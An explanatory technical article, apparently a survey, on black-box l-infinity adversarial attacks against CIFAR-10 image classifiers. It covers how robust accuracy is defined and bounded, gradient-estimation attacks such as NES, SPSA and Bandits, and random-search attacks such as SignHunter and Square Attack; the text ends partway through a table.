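# Black-box l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers: how they measure robustness and what their results can show

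## What is measured when a classifier is attacked through its outputs?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. In a black-box attack, someone who can submit pictures and read the classifier's answers, but cannot see its inner workings, searches for a slightly altered picture that it gets wrong. Researchers run these attacks to learn what an outsider could do to a system and to measure how well a classifier holds up when its input changes a little. They report this measurement as a percentage, called robust accuracy. Many of these measurements use one small dataset, CIFAR-10, and one fixed limit on the size of the change.

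### The pictures and the answers

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* sorts into ten non-overlapping classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Developers train classifiers on 50,000 images and keep the other 10,000, exactly 1,000 per class, for testing. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each number is a one-byte integer from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1.

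CIFAR-10 is nearly solved as an ordinary recognition task. The early networks that Krizhevsky lists as baselines classified between 82% and 89% of the test images correctly, while *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best published accuracy at 99.5%.

For each image, a classifier returns ten scores, one per class. These are usually probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. A blurry cat might get 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.08 spread over the other eight classes, so the label would be "cat". Below, f(x) is the label that classifier f gives to image x.

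### Which changes count

A neural network that classifies unaltered images accurately can still misclassify images with changes that a person would hardly notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Instead of adding random noise, they searched for the changes that most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this weakness to the networks being close to linear, and showed a quick way to produce such altered images, known as adversarial examples.

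"Hardly noticeable" is too vague to score, so researchers put an arithmetical limit in its place. Take an image x whose true class is y, and write xᵢ for the i-th of its 3,072 values on the scale from 0 to 1. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example at radius ε (epsilon) if it meets three conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The second condition is the l-infinity constraint. It is named after the l-infinity norm, which measures the distance between two lists of numbers as the largest difference between corresponding entries. The third condition keeps x′ a valid image.

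On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because no level lies below 0. The constraint limits only the size of each change, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, raising some and lowering others. Even if the attacker keeps to whole levels, each value has up to 17 possible settings, so one image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, or roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros.

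*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that a small radius is used on the assumption that such a small change leaves the true class the same, so the classifier's answer should not change either. This assumption fails at large radii. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey square. The figure of 8/255 is a convention that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the best-known public ranking of defended classifiers, adopted from earlier work.

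The definition above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and succeeds only if f(x′) = t. Getting a cat labelled "truck" is harder than getting it labelled anything but "cat", and every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so success rates for the two goals are not directly comparable. Croce and colleagues count any wrong label as a success.

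### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has a copy of the model, including its weights, can compute its gradient, a list of 3,072 numbers that give the rate at which the classifier's error grows as each colour value in the image rises. From this one calculation, the attacker learns whether to raise or lower each value to increase the error. Attacks that use the gradient this way are called gradient-based, or white-box.

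Without the weights, the attacker has to learn from queries, submitting one image and receiving one output each time. In a score-based attack, the output is the full set of scores. Suppose a small alteration lowers the blurry cat's "cat" score from 0.62 to 0.58. The label is still "cat", but the attacker now knows that the alteration helped and can build on it. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based, the attacker receives only the label "cat" both times and sees no effect from any alteration until the label changes.

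An attacker can also create images without querying the target, by taking or training a separate model for the same task, called a surrogate model. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate and hopes that the resulting images fool the target too. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one of their networks could also fool another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues) tests classifiers under all four forms of access. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides the black-box forms in the same way and calls surrogate-based attacks "transfer-based".

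Real services fall between these categories. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes Clarifai's nudity filter, which returned a probability; Google's Cloud Vision service, which gave scores for only some of the top classes; and Google Photos, which showed labels without scores. Queries also cost money, about $2,400 per million at Clarifai's price of $2.40 per thousand after the first 2,500. Experimenters therefore set a query budget, the largest number of queries they allow per image before counting the attack as a failure.

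### From broken images to a percentage

Take N test images x₁, …, x_N with true classes y₁, …, y_N. The quantity that everyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change:

true robust accuracy = (1/N) × the number of images i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every permitted x′

"Every permitted x′" includes the unaltered image, since a change of zero is within the limit. An image that the classifier already gets wrong therefore never counts as robust.

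Nobody can compute this by trying all the permitted versions, and cleverer routes do not scale well either. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method avoids running times that explode as the network grows. So researchers run an attack A, which takes each image xᵢ and hands back one permitted image A(xᵢ), and they count what is left:

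measured robust accuracy = (1/N) × the number of images i for which f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ

Papers about attacks often report the attack success rate instead. In the untargeted version that Dong and colleagues give, the denominator is smaller, because it leaves out the images that the classifier had wrong anyway:

attack success rate = (the number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ) ÷ (the number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

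Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack breaks 3,600 of those. That leaves 5,400 correct images out of 10,000, a measured robust accuracy of 54%. The attack success rate is 3,600 out of 9,000, or 40%. The two figures do not add up to 100%, and a reader who subtracts one from the other's hundred will be off by six points. Provided that the attack leaves the initially wrong images as they are, the conversion is

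measured robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

which here gives 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. A success rate on its own can mislead about which classifier is better. A second classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy and a 35% success rate against it looks sturdier than the first, yet it ends up with 52% of the test images right, two points fewer.

### Why the measured figure can only be too high

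Suppose an image is truly robust, so that the classifier labels every permitted version of it correctly. Whatever image the attack hands back is one of those permitted versions, so the classifier labels that correctly too. Every truly robust image is therefore among the attack's survivors. The survivors may also include images for which a fooling version exists and the attack missed it. Counting both groups gives

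true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

for any attack, with any form of access and any query budget, as long as the attack respects the constraint and both figures refer to the same test images.

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, since anyone can submit the fooling picture again. A failed attack does not by itself prove that the classifier is robust there, because the attacker may have run out of queries, picked a poor method or made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. They also point out that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. Attacks search much more efficiently than random testing, but a few thousand queries still cover only a tiny fraction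 of the permitted set. If many different, carefully tuned attacks fail on the same image, that is decent evidence of robustness but not proof.

Measured robust accuracy can be well above the true value. Dong and colleagues ran three score-based attacks at 8/255 on one classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 87.3%. They measured robust accuracies of 65.5%, 61.1% and 48.6%, which correspond to attack success rates from 25% to 44%. The classifier's true robust accuracy can be no higher than 48.6%, so the two higher figures mostly reflect the limits of the attacks that produced them.

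Even a strong standard test can overestimate robustness. Bunzel lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the field's usual set of test attacks. The RobustBench leaderboard records that a further attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second, behind a classifier at 73.71%.

To bound the true figure from below, researchers need proof instead of search. A verifier is a program that computes a guaranteed minimum, over all permitted changes, for the gap between the true class's score and each of the others. If that minimum is above zero, no adversarial example exists for the image. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, work on training networks for which such proofs succeed. The share of images with a proof is the certified accuracy, and it sits on the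 other side of the unknown quantity:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

The lower and upper bounds are occasionally close. One small network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and a measured accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and colleagues observe that for most networks the proofs cover far fewer images than the network still labels correctly under attack. Their ranking uses only the upper bound, which comes from the attacks.

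All of this assumes a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same image. Some defences add fresh random noise at each query, so an image that fools the classifier once may not fool it again, and a single success is not conclusive. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their ranking partly because robust accuracy has to be defined differently for them.

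### Training against attacks

An ordinary classifier has almost no robustness to measure at this radius. The undefended network on RobustBench gets 94.78% of the test images right without an attack and 0.0% under attack, and all three of Dong and colleagues' score-based attacks also reduced their undefended network's accuracy to 0.0%. Accuracies between these extremes come mostly from adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried early on and Mądry and colleagues put into its standard form. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as two nested problems. The attacker's inner problem is to find the permitted change that makes the classifier's error on an image as large as possible, and the trainer's outer problem is to choose the weights that make this worst error as small as possible on average over the images. In practice, the trainer runs a short gradient-based attack on each image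 in a batch, adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked versions correctly, and repeats this with the next batch. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of two colour levels each, with the total change limited to eight levels.

Their network reached 95.2% accuracy with normal training. After adversarial training it managed 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step gradient-based attack. Results have improved a good deal since, and the leaderboard's top classifier now has 93.68% and 73.71%. The cost in ordinary accuracy has not gone away, though. Bunzel averaged 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers and got 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, with the first figure about 7.6 points below that of undefended networks of matching design. (More than half of the matches are to a related design, but with exact matches only, the gap is 7.9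 points.)

Adversarial training is one-sided in the same way as the measurement. The attack used in training finds a harmful change to the image, but not necessarily the worst one, so training minimises what Melis and colleagues describe as a lower bound on the worst-case error. The trained network can therefore be well defended against that attack but less so against others.

### Why attack without gradients at all?

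True robust accuracy depends on whether a fooling image exists, not on what the attacker can see. An attacker with the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can and can also compute the gradient, so attacking without it seems likely to give a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. Researchers still had two reasons to use black-box attacks.

One reason to attack a classifier through its outputs was realism, since companies keep their models on their own servers. Before *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), attackers needed either the model's internals or a good supply of training data. Papernot and colleagues used only the labels that a network hosted by the company MetaMind gave to images they had chosen. They trained a surrogate model on those labels and computed adversarial examples on it. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24%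 of these examples.

The other reason is that gradient-based attacks can give a misleading measure of robustness. Some defences make the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples without removing them, a problem known as gradient masking, so a gradient-based attack can fail even though the examples are still there. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend running at least one attack that doesn't use the target's gradient.

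## How can an attack estimate a gradient from scores?

A score-based attacker cannot compute the gradient without the model's weights, but can estimate it by changing the image slightly, querying the model and measuring how much the scores change. With enough queries, the attacker could then proceed exactly as a gradient-based attack does, but the large number required is a problem.

The attacker first reduces the ten scores to one number. A common choice is the margin loss L(x), which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. For the blurry cat, with 0.62 for cat and 0.30 for dog, L is 0.32. The attacker tries to push L below zero, which changes the predicted label.

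### One colour value at a time

The most direct method is to raise a single colour value by a small amount h, query the result, lower the value by h instead, and query again. The slope of the loss for value i is then

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on these finite differences. Each slope costs two queries, so one full gradient costs 2 × 3,072 = 6,144. A budget of 10,000 queries buys one gradient and part of a second, while attacks that follow gradients usually take many steps.

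ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient at a time. In each round, it picks 128 colour values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries and adjusts those values. A run of 1,000 rounds, the setting for CIFAR-10, still uses 256,000 queries. The attack fooled an undefended network on all 200 images that Chen and colleagues tried, and the average size of its changes was close to that of a gradient-based version (0.200 against 0.180). These sizes are Euclidean distances, which ZOO is designed to keep small. It enforces no l-infinity radius, so its success rate is not comparable with results at a radius of 8/255.

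### Random directions: NES

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the colour values at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its derivatives. Let u be a list of 3,072 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker queries x + σu and x − σu for some small σ. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2σ, is approximately the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying u by this slope gives a very rough estimate of the gradient. The errors are random, so averaging the estimates from many directions reduces them.

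One step of the attack, starting from the current version x of an original image x₀, goes like this:

1. Draw n random directions u₁, …, uₙ.
2. Query x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ for each of them, which takes 2n queries.
3. Compute the estimate ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) × the sum over i of [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.
4. Move every colour value by a fixed amount α against the sign of its estimated slope: x ← x − α sign(ĝ).
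5. Clip every value to within ε of its original in x₀, and to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.001 and the two queries for one direction u return margins of 0.3206 and 0.3196. The slope along u is 0.001/0.002 = 0.5, so this pair adds 0.5u to the sum and shifts the step towards −u, the direction in which the margin falls.

The fourth step ignores how steep each slope is because the l-infinity constraint lets every value move by the full amount, whatever the others do. If the loss is linear, the best move is to shift each value as far as allowed in whichever direction helps. The fifth step, called projection, keeps the image legal. If a red value began at 120 and now stands at 127, a step of two levels would take it to 129, and clipping returns it to 128. (Some papers, such as *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), write the fourth step with a plus sign, because their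 L is a loss that the attacker wants to raise.)

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network took images with 268,203 colour values, so estimating one gradient coordinate by coordinate would have taken 536,406 queries. With NES, they got the network to output a wrong label chosen in advance for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They set σ to 0.001 and n to 50. In their text, n is the number of queried points, but in their pseudocode it is the number of pairs, which would mean twice as many queries. Here, n is always the number of pairs.

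### Random signs: SPSA

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an older relative of NES. Each entry of the random direction is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each query moves every colour value up or down by the same amount. Classical SPSA divides by the entries of the direction, whereas NES multiplies by them. Both give the same result for +1 and −1, but normally distributed entries can be arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by them could make the estimate huge.

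In practice, the choice between the two methods hardly matters. When Uesato and colleagues ran both against an undefended ImageNet network with the same amount of computation, the remaining accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (Hayes, 2018) compared normal, sign and uniform random directions on similar images and found them about equally good. Attacks differ more in how people run them. Uesato and colleagues cared more about finding adversarial examples reliably than about limiting queries, so they used batches of 8,192 per step for up to 100 steps. SPSA can need far fewer queries against an easy target. On CIFAR-10, it reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% within 2,048 queries per image.

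### How accurate is the estimate?

Using fifty pairs takes 100 queries a step, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows 100 steps. Measuring the full gradient just once would take 6,144 queries, but fifty slopes cannot determine its 3,072 unknown numbers. The usual measure of the estimate's accuracy is the cosine between the estimate ĝ and the true gradient g, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

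Assume that the loss is linear over the small distance σ, so that each pair of queries returns the slope along u exactly. Write d for the number of colour values and |g| for the length of the gradient. For normally distributed directions, two averages follow:

average of ĝ · g = |g|²

average of |ĝ|² = |g|² × (d + n + 1)/n

The first line says that the estimate has the right component along the true gradient. The second says that the estimate is far too long, because each u points mostly in directions that have nothing to do with g. Dividing the first average by |g| and by the square root of the second gives

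cosine ≈ √(n/(d + n + 1)) = √(50/3,123) ≈ 0.13

which is an angle of about 83 degrees, close to perpendicular. Random signs change the +1 in the formula to −1, and so does the general error formula of Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, when the directions have equal length and no preferred orientation. *QEBA* (2020) derives the same dependence on the square root of n/d for an attack that sees only labels.

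A more accurate estimate takes many more pairs. Increasing the number from 50 to 200 raises the cosine only to 0.25, and reaching 0.5 takes about 1,024 pairs.

A better calculation could get hardly any more out of the same fifty slopes if the attacker knows nothing else about the gradient. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) argues that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the standard way to fit unknowns to too few measurements, and that least squares is optimal here. The paper's explicit bound for 100 queries on ImageNet-sized images is too loose to establish the near-equivalence, since it allows a gap of 1.25|g|² where the gap can never exceed |g|². But the arithmetic for CIFAR-10 supports it, because the best fit to fifty random slopes has a cosine of about √(50/3,072), or 0.128, with the true gradient, compared with 0.127 for NES.

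Random directions lose their advantage when an attacker has enough queries to measure the full gradient. With 3,072 pairs, NES reaches a cosine of only 0.71 with the true gradient, while measuring each colour value separately would recover the gradient of a linear loss exactly. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) similarly reports that averaging over random directions is less accurate than solving for the gradient from the same number of samples.

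### Why a poor estimate still makes progress

An estimate with a cosine of 0.13 is still much better than a random direction, which in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the gradient and is as likely to point downhill as uphill. When the loss is linear, the NES estimate never points downhill, so a move directly against it never raises the loss. This is because each pair contributes the square of its slope to ĝ · g.

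The signed step then applies this weak tendency across the whole image. If all the true slopes are of similar size, about 55% of the signs in ĝ are correct. Moving 55% of the colour values the right way and 45% the wrong way lowers the loss by about 10% as much as a perfect signed step would. Using the same 100 queries to measure fifty values separately, and moving only those, would achieve 1.6% of the perfect step's reduction.

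The gains also add up over steps. If the gradient stays roughly constant, a typical colour value makes about 55 moves in the right direction and 45 in the wrong one over 100 steps, for a net gain of ten. Chance also shifts individual values by about ten moves, so many finish on the wrong side of where they started. But the loss depends on all 3,072 values together, and most of them have moved the right way.

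Even a rough estimate of the gradient can be enough to fool an undefended network. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used the correct gradient sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the colour values and a random sign for the rest, then took a single step of size 0.05. About 60% of the signs were therefore correct, and the network misclassified more than 60% of the images.

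An attacker with a small query budget should often prefer many rough steps to a few good ones. With a fixed step size, going from 50 to 200 pairs per step doubles the progress per step but leaves a quarter as many steps. *AutoZOOM* (2018) uses one direction per step until it finds a first adversarial image, then averages over several to make the change to the image smaller. However, Uesato and colleagues found that large batches start succeeding later but eventually succeed on more images.

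### Bandits: using what the attacker already knows

The limit on accuracy applies when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry point out that real gradients are partly predictable. In an NES attack on ImageNet, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so averaging the gradient over blocks of pixels preserves much of it.

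Their attack, Bandits, takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the loss from that action. The attack carries a guess v of the gradient from one step to the next. In each round, it draws one random direction u and makes two queries, with the image shifted slightly along v + δu and along v − δu, where δ sets how far the attack explores around its guess. If the first shift raises the classifier's loss more, v moves towards u, and otherwise away from it. The attack then takes a signed step along v and clips the image as NES does. It can move the image after every two queries because v still holds information from earlier ones.

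To use the similarity between pixels, the attack stores one entry of v for each square tile and colour, and enlarges v to full size before applying it. On ImageNet, with at most 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Carrying the guess forward cut this to 11.6%, and adding tiles of 6 by 6 pixels cut it to 4.6%. On the images that NES attacked successfully, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,214 with the first change and to 703 with both.

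Tiles may well help less on CIFAR-10, where a 6-pixel tile spans almost a fifth of the image's width. Tiles of 2 by 2 pixels would reduce the unknowns from 3,072 to 768. With fifty fresh pairs, this would raise the estimate's cosine to 0.25, but that is its cosine with the block-averaged gradient. The estimate is closer to the full gradient than one made without tiles only if the block-averaged gradient has a cosine above about 0.51 with the full gradient.

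### NATTACK: learning a distribution

NES improves one image at a time. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for a region of the permitted set in which adversarial images are common. It describes this region by a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a mean μ that the attack learns. The attack passes each sample through a smooth function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, clips the result to within ε of the original image, and then queries the classifier.

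In each round, the attack draws 300 samples and records their losses. It standardises the losses by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, then moves μ towards the samples with below-average loss and away from the rest. The attack runs for at most 600 rounds, or 180,000 queries. Once μ is well placed, most new samples from the distribution should fool the classifier.

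The update for μ is also an evolution strategy, so NATTACK follows the gradient of the average loss over the whole distribution. Unlike NES, it clips each sampled image before the query, so it scores only images that it would be allowed to submit. NES measures slopes around a point and then clips the resulting step, which may undo part of it. Averaging over a wide spread also smooths out a jagged loss. Li and colleagues tested the effect of these differences on one defended CIFAR-10 network. Moving the clipping inside the query raised the success rate of NES from 42.3% to 54.7%, and adding the smooth mapping and standardised losses raised it to 90.9%.

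### Where the estimates break down

All these methods need the loss to change measurably when the image does. Trained networks often give nearly all the probability to one class, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds 0.99999999 to exactly 1, so small changes to the image then don't change the top score. Chen and colleagues found it essential to take logarithms of the probabilities before computing the margin. Most classifiers compute their probabilities from raw scores called logits. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, which keeps changing even when the probabilities barely change. This works only if the classifier returns small probabilities in full, because a runner-up score rounded to 0.0000 has no logarithm.

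A loss can also change in steps, for instance when a classifier compresses or rounds its input first. The difference between two loss values is then zero if both points lie on the same step, and misleadingly large if they lie on opposite sides of an edge. Li and colleagues suspect that such roughness is why NES did badly on some of the defended networks they tried.

Noise in the outputs, which a defender can add on purpose, harms the estimate more when the differences between margins are smaller. The two margins in the earlier example, 0.3206 and 0.3196, differed by only 0.001. Suppose that every returned margin carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and that the gradient has length 0.5. The cosine for fifty pairs then falls from 0.127 to 0.073, and the attacker needs about 150 pairs to make up for it. Increasing σ can avoid the need for extra pairs. At σ = 0.01, the differences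 are ten times as large and the cosine for fifty pairs recovers to 0.125, provided that the loss is still close to linear over the longer distance. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives how many samples and what sampling distance various estimators need when the function values are noisy.

Rounding the scores has a similar effect. If a service reports two decimals, both queries in the example return 0.62 for cat and 0.30 for dog, and the attacker learns nothing from the pair. Occasionally, the scores from two queries fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the estimated slope jumps to 5, ten times the true value. Measuring one colour value at a time is even more fragile, because changing a single value by 0.001 would typically move the margin by about 0.00002, some 55 times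 less than changing all of them along a random direction.

The attacker therefore needs a σ large enough to produce measurable differences in the loss, but small enough that the loss curves little over that distance. Paired queries work over a much wider range of σ, because curvature affects the queries on both sides about equally and cancels when the attacker subtracts them. Hayes varied σ from 0.0001 to 0.01 in targeted attacks with up to a million queries. The paired attacks succeeded on every image at every setting. A one-sided version of SPSA, which compares each random change with the unchanged image, succeeded on 99.89% of images at the smallest σ and on 9.88% at the largest. At its best setting, the one-sided version used a median of 10,244 queries, the fewest of any attack, so it can save queries if the attacker already knows the right σ.

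Very small values of σ are also a problem in real-world attacks that submit ordinary image files, which store only whole colour levels, about 0.004 apart. At σ = 0.001, rounding to the nearest level would erase the random change in about 95% of the colour values before the classifier saw the image.

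## How does random search find a perturbation without a gradient?

Gradient estimates depend on tiny changes to the image, which rounding and noise can easily hide. An attacker can instead change colour values by the full permitted amount, keep the change if it lowers the margin and undo it otherwise. At a radius of 8/255, each changed value moves by exactly eight levels, so an ordinary image file stores the result without rounding.

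### Why the search can stay at the corners

The permitted images form a box with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. At a corner of this box, every value is at one of its two limits, so a red value of 120 becomes 112 or 128.

If the loss is linear, one of the corners is always a best choice for the attacker, for the same reason that NES takes signed steps. Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss along value i. Then

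L(x′) = L(x) + the sum over i of gᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

Each term involves a single colour value, so the attacker can minimise the terms separately by moving every value to one of its limits. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes this as a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

Neural networks are not linear, so the conclusion needs testing. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran a gradient-based attack to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most of the final changes were at +ε or −ε. This is limited evidence, because such attacks take signed steps that push values towards those limits anyway. On 100 images, searches confined to the corners, where every change is +ε or −ε, reached about the same loss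 as the gradient-based attack or a slightly higher one, which is more convincing evidence.

The box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, or about 10⁹²⁵. This is far fewer than the about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted images, but still far too many to try one by one.

### Switching blocks of values

Moon and colleagues reduce the number of choices by giving neighbouring pixels the same sign. Their attack, Parsimonious, divides each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which makes 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. All of them start at −ε. The attack queries the classifier to measure how much the loss would rise if each block switched to +ε, and switches the block with the largest gain. It repeats this until no switch raises the loss, then checks whether switching any block back would raise it. It then splits each block into four and continues with the smaller blocks.

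Remeasuring every remaining block after each switch would use up the query budget. The attack avoids this by assuming diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a switch never gains more later than it would have gained earlier. A block's old measurement is then an upper limit on its current gain. The attack remeasures only the block with the highest limit, and if that block's new gain still exceeds the limits of all the others, it must be the best choice.

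The assumption does not always hold, as Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel classifier. Switching one pixel raises the loss by 0.57, and then switching the other raises it by another 1.43. The shortcut can therefore pick the wrong block, although it works well in practice. On 1,000 images that the adversarially trained network initially classified correctly, with a radius of 8/255 and up to 20,000 queries, Parsimonious succeeded on 48.0%, Bandits on 38.6% and NES on 29.5%. On the images where NES succeeded, the three attacks averaged 247, 520 and 2,872 queries respectively.

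*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which starts with much larger groups. It flips the sign of every change at once and keeps the flip unless the loss gets worse for the attacker. It then does the same with each half of the list of 3,072 values, each quarter, each eighth and so on down to single values. Each group is a continuous stretch of the list, so it need not be a compact patch of the picture.

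Flipping signs in large groups saves queries when most of the values in a group need the same correction. Suppose all slopes have the same size, and the starting signs are right in the first half of the list and wrong in the second. SignHunter fixes every sign within three queries, while flipping the values one at a time would take 3,073. A full pass takes up to 8,191 queries on a CIFAR-10 image. If the loss is close to linear over the distance ε, the result after that pass is at least as good as that of the one-step gradient attack, which moves every value by ε against its slope.

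Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested SignHunter on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which Mądry's group had used for a public challenge. With 5,000 queries per image, SignHunter cut accuracy to 47.16%. The best earlier black-box entry had reduced accuracy to 63.39%. But those entries used surrogate models and never queried the target, so much of the improvement may come from SignHunter's ability to query it.

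### One random proposal at a time

Parsimonious and SignHunter work through their groups systematically. Random search, which Rastrigin described in 1963, is simpler. It makes a random change, evaluates it, and keeps it if the result improves.

SimBA, an attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2019, is close to this basic form. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) describe its step in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*. The attack picks a direction at random from a fixed set, such as single colour values or wave patterns, and moves the image slightly along it. If the loss doesn't improve, it tries the opposite move, and if that fails too, it leaves the image unchanged. Each direction therefore takes one or two queries. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) criticise SimBA for making small changes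 that later steps cannot undo, because each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Their own attack changes whole squares by the full permitted amount. It uses the margin loss and works as follows:

1. Cover the original image x₀ with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, raise or lower its red, green and blue values by ε, choosing each sign at random. Clip the values to the range from 0 to 1 and query the result.
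2. Look up the current side length h of the square in a fixed schedule.
3. Pick a random position at which an h by h square fits inside the image.
4. For each colour channel, draw +2ε or −2ε with equal probability and add it to every value of that colour in the square.
5. Clip every value to within ε of its original in x₀, and to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Query the new image. Keep it if its margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise go back to the previous image.
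7. Return to the second step, unless the margin is below zero or the budget has run out.

The step of 2ε moves a value from one limit to the other. If a red value was originally 120 and is now 112, adding 16 levels brings it to 128. If it is already 128, adding 16 gives 144, and clipping returns it to 128. All the red values in the square therefore end up at their upper limit, regardless of earlier changes. Each of the three channels can go to its upper or lower limit, so each square has eight possible colours.

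Squares can also lie anywhere and overlap, whereas the blocks of Parsimonious stay on a fixed grid. A later square can overwrite part of an earlier one, so the search can undo a poor change. But it can't accept a temporary rise in the margin, so a run may get stuck at an image that no single square improves. Restarting with new stripes may then succeed.

Random search only has to compare two margins to see which is lower. A square usually changes the margin much more than NES's small test changes do, so rounded scores affect random search less. Random search can also improve the image after every query, while NES needs a batch of queries for each step. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, its only black-box component, partly because the attack does not depend on gradients.

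For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replace the margin with cross-entropy, here minus the logarithm of the target class's probability. They found that the attack needed more queries with the margin, and suspect this is because the strongest competing class keeps changing, so successive updates to the image tend to cancel out.

### How the squares shrink

Large squares make quick progress at first. Later, most large squares would spoil more values than they correct, so the attack needs smaller ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues control the size through p, the share of pixels that a square covers. The side length is √(p × w²), rounded to the nearest positive whole number, where w is the image's width. In a run of 10,000 iterations, p halves after iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000.

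For a CIFAR-10 image, w² is 1,024. Starting from p = 0.05, the square root of 51.2 is 7.16, so the first squares are 7 pixels wide. The rest of the schedule follows in the same way:

| Iterations | p | Square root of 1,024p | Side in pixels | Possible positions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
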